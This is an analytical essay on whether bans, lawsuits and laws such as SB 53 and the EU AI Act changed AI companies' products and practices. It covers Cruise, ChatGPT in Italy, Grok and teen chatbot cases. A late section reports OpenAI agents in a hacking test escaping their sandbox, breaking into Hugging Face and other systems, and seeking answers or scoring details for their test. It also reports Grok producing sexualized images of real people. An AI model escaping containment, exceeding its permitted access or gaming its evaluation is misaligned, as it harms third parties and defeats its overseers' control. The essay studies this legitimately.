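Volkswagen's staff had to write software to detect the emissions test, but frontier AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to, so a similar problem can arise without a dishonest engineer. The nearest equivalent of a road test is for outsiders to examine samples of what models do in ordinary use, including inside the company before release. These samples would reveal much less about a rare catastrophe than about frequent problems. A car emits exhaust on every trip, but a dangerous model might behave well in every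 sample and still cause a catastrophe later.

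## What AI companies did when their products were blocked or they were sued

AI companies have faced both threats that changed behavior in older industries. Some have lost permission to operate, as Volkswagen did when regulators refused to approve its diesels, and others have been sued by injured people, as medical device makers were. The companies below all changed a product afterwards.

| Company | Threat | Response | What outsiders measured later |
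|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | California suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023 | Stopped all driverless trips within days | Nothing, because its driverless taxis never returned |
| OpenAI, in Italy | Italy ordered it to stop using Italians' data on March 30, 2023 | New privacy forms and an age question by April 28, 2023 | No known count of children still using ChatGPT |
| xAI | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, 2026 | Curbs on editing photos of people on January 14 | Reporters could still get sexualized images most of the time |
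| OpenAI, over teenagers | The Raine family sued in August 2025 | Parental controls on September 29, 2025 | How well its model notices distress, but not whether the controls work |
| Character.AI | Families sued from 2024, and the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, 2025 | No known test of its age checks |

In every case, the timing is consistent with the threat of enforcement having caused the change. It is harder to show that it did, that the change cost the company much, or that anyone became safer.

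### Cruise and its driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that the department also believed Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the crash. It is hard to tell whether the DMV would have suspended the permits for the crash alone.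 Although the earlier worry was that liability punishes companies for being candid, a regulator that controls permits can also impose severe penalties for concealment.

The suspension had no end date, and the department would not lift it until Cruise met its requirements. The order applied only in California, but Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere, saying it wanted to "earn public trust," as Hull and Welch (2023) report in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the taxi pull over after the collision. The chief executive resigned that month, and in December the company cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.

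The recall was safety work because it changed how the cars would behave in a similar crash. But Cruise's total spending went down. According to The Robot Report, GM lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, before the suspension. GM then planned to cut Cruise's budget by about $1 billion in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining money went to safety.

Cruise returned to the roads in a few cities in 2024 with human drivers on board. That December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension had made both problems worse. It left Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as the only company that could legally offer robotaxi rides in California, according to The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless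 Vehicle Permits*. GM had recently told investors that Cruise might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

Fines played almost no part. In late 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to federal prosecutors over its reporting of the crash. Together, the payments equaled about six hours of GM's losses on Cruise in the quarter before the suspension.

Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and continued to carry passengers, so a general loss of confidence in driverless cars doesn't explain why Cruise stopped. Waymo later expanded to Los Angeles, and there is no public sign that Cruise's punishment slowed it down. Waymo may have become more careful about what it told regulators, or it may have been careful already.

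Nobody could measure whether Cruise's cars had become safer, because they never again carried passengers without a driver. Ending the service removed the danger from its cars, but whether the public became safer depends on how people traveled instead, such as by Waymo, in a taxi with a human driver or in their own cars.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

OpenAI's dispute with Italy began with a bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations on March 20, 2023, and may have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI fixed it the same day, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began to examine ChatGPT more widely. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training models on personal data, had not told people it was doing so, and let children sign up without an age check.

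On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Twelve days later it offered to suspend the order on nine conditions, which its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists. Seven were due by the end of April, and OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met them. OpenAI published an explanation of how it uses personal data in training and gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use or asking for their data to be deleted. New users now had to enter a date of birth. ChatGPT turned away anyone who gave an age under 13 and asked those between 13 and 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed.

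Some of this work had started before the block. OpenAI told the Garante that its lawyers had begun documenting a legal basis on January 11, and that users had been able to opt out of having their conversations used for training ever since ChatGPT's launch, with an online form available from February. The block probably sped up these changes and made them more thorough. The age question is easier to credit to the Garante, since OpenAI had not asked users their age at registration before the block.

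The hardest request to meet was to let people correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to do this and offered deletion instead, which the Garante had allowed where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI later said it corrected errors where it could and otherwise kept the information out of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI had until September 30 to introduce stronger age checks. The day before, it told the Garante that it had hired Yoti, a company that verifies ages. After a trial, users could choose between a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age, a scan of an identity document, and a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti passes only the result to OpenAI. The selfie estimates were off by an average of 1.79 years, so many 12-year-olds could pass as 13.

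OpenAI introduced these checks only for users in Italy. The product and technology were the same everywhere, and the main difference was a regulator's order, so this is strong evidence that the order caused the checks. It is also evidence against a wider deterrent effect, since the prospect of similar orders elsewhere did not lead OpenAI to extend the checks to other countries at the time.

The Garante found that OpenAI had not met the condition that it run a public information campaign. OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, but it had not agreed the campaign with the Garante or reached much of the public. ChatGPT was already back online by the campaign's deadline, so OpenAI had less to lose by not complying. This cannot fully explain the failure, because OpenAI did introduce the age checks, which were due even later.

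In November 2024, 19 months after the block, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate," according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later.

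The Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza* (2026) annulled the order against OpenAI from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. It ruled that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognized in February 2024, and the court held that the case should have moved after that recognition. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations.

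The ruling offers companies a way to lower their chance of paying a fine without changing a product. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the ruling opens an enforcement gap when a company launches an AI service. A company could launch from outside the EU, open an office in a member state while other countries investigate, and have the cases moved there. OpenAI does not seem to have planned this, since it founded its Irish subsidiary six days before the block. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle: "One Fine, Zero Survivors," whereas the block had led to changes within a month.

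### Grok's sexualized images

In the summer of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Grok is built into Musk's social network X, where it can post its answers publicly. Around the new year, users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, and it published pictures of women and some children in tiny bikinis or degrading poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

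Indonesia blocked Grok over explicit images on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Before the blocks, xAI's responses had required little of it. Musk laughed off the trend. When Malaysia's communications regulator demanded safeguards, xAI and X pointed to the tools that let users report images, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). X also limited image generation to paying users, which critics said did little to solve the problem.

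The following Wednesday xAI announced stricter curbs. It stopped Grok from producing sexualized images in public posts and said it would block images of people in skimpy clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal," without naming them. Pressure had come from Europe as well as from Indonesia and Malaysia. The Jakarta Post's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports that Britain, France and Italy had opened investigations, and that Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, could fine a company up to 10 percent of its revenue or ask a court to have the site blocked. Growing public anger had already led to the paywall, but the stricter curbs came only after governments began to act.

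Nine reporters from the news agency Reuters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives their results. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often stating that the person had not consented.

| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
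| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. The success rate fell between the two rounds, but if Grok had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Reuters also had no matching figures from before the curbs, so the tests measured how much of the problem remained but not how much xAI had removed.

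Reuters found that the public account no longer produced nearly as many images, but the chatbot still made them in private conversations. Reducing the public posts probably prevented a good deal of harm, since X could spread a picture to a huge audience at once. The public posts were also the part of the problem that journalists and officials could see most easily.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing was technically possible and xAI could have offered the same protection before any government acted. The comparison doesn't show why its rivals refused. They may have feared the law more, had more to lose with advertisers and business customers, or thought such images were wrong.

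xAI may have aimed to satisfy the law and go no further. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, which US laws on abusive images are more likely to cover, and the company had promised to block images only where they were illegal. On this reading the legal threat did change Grok, but only as far as xAI thought the law reached.

When Reuters asked for comment, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies." Popchanovska and colleagues classify denial separately from measures that reduce risk, because denial can delay the information that regulators and the public need to act. Neither X nor xAI would tell Reuters whether it had changed the system between the two rounds.

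The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On December 3, more than ten months later, Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU could enforce the law. In October, Ofcom (2026) published a further update on its own Grok investigation. The update also covered X's first quarterly report on how it handles complaints about hate and terror content. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), X had become faster at moderating such content, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well the platform removed it.

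The rules have also tightened for other companies. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in early December. These rules also apply to companies that were never in the news, regardless of how the Grok investigations end.

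### Chatbots and teenagers

Adam Raine, a California high school student, killed himself in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI then announced a series of changes and released the main one, parental controls, on September 29.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* explains how the controls work. A parent sends an invitation by email, and the teenager has to accept it. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its voice and image features, and choose a version that shows less about topics such as dieting and sex. Parents cannot read the conversations, but if ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress, a human reviewer decides whether to alert the parent.

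The parental controls changed the product, but they work only if a parent knows about them and the teenager accepts the invitation. A teenager who is hiding a crisis from the family has good reason to decline.

OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, Lauren Jonas, said the company had "felt urgency around this for a while." In the Italian case, OpenAI had sent the Garante a list of possible age checks in May 2023, more than two years before the lawsuit. The list included related measures, such as AI estimates of a user's age and ways of confirming a parent's consent. By the time it was sued, OpenAI had also been using outside age checks in Italy for almost that long. The lawsuit therefore probably made an existing idea more urgent. The FTC added to the pressure on September 11, when it asked seven companies how their chatbots affect children.

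OpenAI also promised in September to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and said it was building software to predict a user's age. A month later Altman announced a more human-sounding ChatGPT and erotica for verified adults. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) treats this as a retreat from that promise. The two plans don't strictly conflict, since one concerns teenagers and the other adults, but allowing riskier content for adults makes teenagers' safety depend more on the age-prediction software, and OpenAI had not yet said when that would be ready.

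In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users hold long conversations with invented characters, announced that it would ban those under 18 from these conversations after November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit further. It promised a new system for checking ages and said teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

Character.AI first responded to the families' lawsuits with smaller measures, such as a separate model for teenagers. Its ban on teenagers talking to its chatbots came about a year after Megan Garcia sued. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed the ban at least partly to questions from regulators. Bad publicity had also continued. Earlier in the month of the ban, journalists had found a character based on the sex offender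 Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step." She pointed out that Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages, or what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost characters they had come to depend on. She also objected that the company had kept the features that make users, including adults, dependent. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides.

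Meta announced that parents would be able to block their children from chatting with its AI characters. Lawsuits against other companies may have prompted the change, which would make it an example of general deterrence. But Reuters had recently reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which gave Meta a separate reason to act.

### Whether the models became better at noticing distress

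Parental controls and age limits leave the model itself unchanged. A deeper change would be to make the model better at detecting when a user is in trouble. OpenAI has reported large gains in this area. In its own tests, the share of GPT-5's answers that followed the company's rules on delusions, psychosis and mania rose from 27 to 93 percent.

An outside test had much less favorable results. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers on nine scripts about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each script, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five signs of distress. The researchers either put all five signs in one message or had the user mention them in passing over 21 messages. They then checked whether the model's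 reply met the standard the support workers had set.

| Models | Standard met when the signs came together | Standard met when they were spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

These results don't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the two tests used different questions and standards. But they suggest that a model can do well on clear, isolated cries for help and still miss most of what a worried friend would notice. New laws in California and New York on companion chatbots have a similar gap. Peart and colleagues point out that the laws cover expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but not distress that emerges indirectly.

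The study offers little support for the idea that being sued makes a company's models better at this. Peart and colleagues name OpenAI, Google and Character.AI as targets of US lawsuits over such harms. Anthropic, which is not on that list, had the best results, while GPT-5.5 was in the weaker group more than a year after the Raine family sued OpenAI. OpenAI's models might have been even worse without the lawsuit, so this comparison between companies doesn't measure the lawsuit's effect. The simulated users were also not specifically teenagers.

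The timing also makes it less clear that the Raine family's lawsuit led OpenAI to improve its models. Peart and colleagues cite a separate simulation in which users hinted at suicide through details such as buying charcoal. GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3 percent of its replies, and GPT-5 did so in 41.7 percent. OpenAI released GPT-5 earlier in the same month that the family sued, so most of that improvement came before the lawsuit unless the researchers tested a later update.

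The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, argues that the safeguards have not done enough and opens by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. The state alleges that minors have become addicted to ChatGPT "with no parental oversight" and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. It also accuses OpenAI of advertising the product to families as safe. The state is asking for an injunction and wants to hold Altman personally liable.

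None of this is proven, but if the number of young children is roughly right, asking for a date of birth does not keep them out. The case could also test Edelman's argument that judges come to accept a company's procedures as proof that it obeyed the law. OpenAI can show that it offers parental controls. A court could accept that as proof, or it could ask how many families use the controls and whether they make teenagers safer.

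### Why the quickest fixes were narrow

None of these companies had paid a large fine before it changed its product. Cruise and OpenAI responded to losing access to a market, and xAI changed its product when more governments were threatening to block it, as Indonesia and Malaysia had. A block costs the company money from the first day, so managers are likely to choose whatever will satisfy the regulator soonest.

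Speed and ease of checking help explain which changes companies made. A company can add a form, an age question or a filter on public posts in days or weeks, and an official can check it in minutes. Retraining a model to recognize gradual distress takes longer, and an official would not notice the difference without a careful test. Grok's improvement, for example, was much clearer in its public posts than in private conversations. Similarly, Google changed its cookie banner only after the French authority objected to the design.

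In their most expensive responses, companies mostly withdrew a product or restricted who could use it. GM closed its robotaxi business, and Character.AI barred teenagers from its main product. Neither step made the technology itself safer for the people who still use it. Cruise's software recall was an exception, but it followed a single well-documented failure that engineers could reproduce and fix, and few harms from chatbots have such a clear technical cause.

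These cases probably also make enforcement look more effective than it is. They became well known partly because the companies responded, and lawsuits that developers ignore get less attention. The narrow fixes are better evidence than they might appear, though, because they reached millions of people in Italy and on X within weeks.

Better measurement would have taken little work. Reuters needed nine reporters and fewer than a hundred requests to find out what Grok would still do. If Malaysia or Ofcom had run the same requests before the curbs and every month afterwards, they would know how much xAI had changed and whether the change lasted after public attention faded.

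## Whether frontier AI laws changed what the labs do

Regulators acted against Grok and ChatGPT over harms that users could see. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with rarer and worse dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and the EU's AI Act covers these along with much else. The two state laws mainly require frontier developers to document how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. By December 2026, California had been able to enforce its law for only eleven months, and the EU had been able to fine developers for only four months. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

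### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of these models that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set risk thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft and manage the risks of using their models internally.

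SB 53 sets no risk threshold and requires no specific safeguards, so a developer complies by describing its own approach in a safety framework and following it. The developer can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Large developers have three further reporting duties under SB 53:

- They must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new model, with a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk.
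- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under this law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

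New York largely copied this model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But New York will give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and a new state office will be able to add reporting rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, so anything developers did about it in 2026 was preparation.

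The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for severe risks and reduce them. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for neglecting them until August 2026 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026).

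A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
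| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Computing operations that trigger the strictest duties | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue | 10^26, plus $500 million in revenue | 10^25 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |

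### What developers did without penalties

Developers had already made safety promises that no government could enforce. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public record of keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

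These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with good but secret defenses against theft would have scored badly. Even so, they are strong evidence that at least some developers act on safety without a legal threat. The wide range of scores also suggests that when promises aren't enforced, how much a company does depends heavily on its own motives.

Safety frameworks came before the laws as well. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that frameworks were already standard practice among the major developers, and justified the law by saying that not all of these developers reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 therefore didn't bring the frameworks into existence, but it could have made them more demanding or made companies more likely to follow them.

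It could also have led labs to publish safety reports more promptly. Several reports were late or missing in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report in August.

A large developer that did the same in California today could face a penalty, but it would have some grounds to dispute it. The law does not count a model as deployed if the developer shares it mainly for development or evaluation, and Google had called its March release experimental. A developer could also argue, as OpenAI did over GPT-4.1, that the rules do not cover its model.

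Proving that the delays have stopped would require a list of every release since January 2026 and the date of each report. In one encouraging early case, OpenAI published a safety report together with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and the dispute that followed was about whether the company had kept its promises. But OpenAI had published reports for most of its major models before the law existed, so publishing this one on time is weak evidence that the law had an effect.

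### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded the passages that supported each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

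No company came close to full marks, partly because the other industries have had decades of practice. It is more useful to compare each company with what AI companies already do. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on each criterion |
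|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Choosing safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, where companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25 percent on setting out how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many companies promised only that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development.

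The scores measure written promises, so a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to. They also can't be compared with the White House scores, which use different criteria.

The best test of whether the laws have improved the frameworks would be to assess them again with the same 65 criteria. The closest later evidence suggests they haven't improved. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the most recent AI Safety Index, a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

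SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their existing promises, but it may also encourage them to make fewer and vaguer ones. A developer that promises to stop training when a model passes a particular test risks a penalty if it continues. It could largely avoid that risk by promising only to consider stopping.

But the timing suggests that the law is not the main cause. Before California could fine anyone, Stelling and colleagues had already found that some commitments grew weaker from one version of a framework to the next. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as the reason.

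### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced its first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meaning the company thought it was capable enough to help cause significant harm.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). At the high level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

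OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework and was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found that the model lacked this ability, although OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

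Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the wording unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

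If OpenAI's reading is right, the only fault was in the drafting. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it when a commercial release depended on the answer, and supplied the tests that showed it had complied. Edelman described employers gaining the same kind of control over discrimination law, but that took decades.

SB 53 gives the state some grounds to challenge such an interpretation. The law excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar excuse for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would first have to decide what the framework required, which is difficult when the wording is loose. California's Department of Justice would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

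OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. If courts treat only that document as binding, the company could leave more ambitious promises in its Preparedness Framework without risking a penalty for breaking them. That might encourage it to promise more, but the public would again have to trust the company to keep its word.

### How smaller developers responded to the AI Act

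There are few frontier labs, and much of their compliance work is confidential. Hugging Face offers a much broader view because millions of developers publish models, datasets and applications there. Most include a "card," a page that describes their work and how to use it.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Two researchers read each of these and agreed on a label, classifying 1,129 as statements about compliance or responsibility. These statements were often only a sentence or two long. The owner might declare that a model complied with the Act, or that users in Europe were responsible for following it. Few explained how anyone had complied.

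Short statements like these take almost no effort to write, so they are a good example of paper compliance when the developer does nothing else. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not check what the developers had done, and a developer could have changed a model without mentioning the law. Many may also have believed that the Act's partial exemption for open-source models applied to them. The low total therefore doesn't mean that only one developer in 3,000 complied.

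Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner relied on a computing threshold as if it were law, though it appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Of the few discussions that mentioned the Act, 15 alleged violations, but one user, whom others had reported for spam, started ten of them. Public complaints look no more reliable here than they were for New York's hiring law.

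The AI Act contributed to a change by at least one developer. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion announced that they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act's 2026 requirements. Like the medical suppliers that feared lawsuits, they found it easier to withdraw a product than to make it comply. They were also simplifying their product range, so they may have given up little.

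### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious test of these laws so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking other computers and had confined them to an isolated environment, but the agents escaped and reached the internet.

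According to OpenAI, the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own. The California Attorney General says the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks.

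SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state, KQED found. An incident counts as critical only if it meets one of four descriptions:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and a person dies or is injured | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Far fewer than 50 casualties, and no sign of $1 billion in damage |
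| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Control was lost, but with no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out this behavior | It began in a safety test |

The last description might apply. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so a prosecutor might argue that the exception for tests does not apply. The prosecutor would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

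Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, and signed Wiener's SB 53 after negotiations had softened it. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. By September, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, he was calling it a mistake that the state had ended up with a narrower law that didn't cover the break-in.

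New York's definition of a critical incident is nearly the same, so its law probably wouldn't have required a report of the break-in either. But the state's new office could require more reporting without waiting for legislators to amend the law. This matters because the most informative incidents are often near misses, in which nobody is hurt but the same failure could do far more damage another time.

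OpenAI disclosed the break-in within days of Hugging Face's own announcement, after which OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret for long. SB 53 can't explain the disclosure, since it imposed no duty to report. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such failures, or may have kept them secret.

### Investigations and California's lawsuit

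Governments found other laws to use. The attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop this kind of testing until it can show that the tests are safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

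California went further. The attorney general's office announced a formal investigation and then served the September 30 subpoena, and it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry obeyed state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on November 16.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. They suit his purpose in one respect, because he wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for a breach of its safety duties. He also wants money returned to people and organizations that lost it, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

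Bonta makes two main arguments, the first of which is about danger. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested hazardous models in an environment it had reason to think was flawed. He also alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with health records, and gained high-level access to OpenAI's own systems. He argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments, which is close to Weil's economic case for liability.

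The other part concerns deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and Bonta alleges that it broke its own policies. If a court agrees, a company could be held liable for breaking its published safety promises even where SB 53 does not apply. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by publishing vaguer ones.

None of these allegations has been proven. In a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. The company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, and created a process for finding and disclosing further incidents.

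Bonta describes OpenAI as much less open. He says it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. Both accounts may be partly true, because a company facing a lawsuit may explain one well-known incident at length but resist handing over evidence about the rest.

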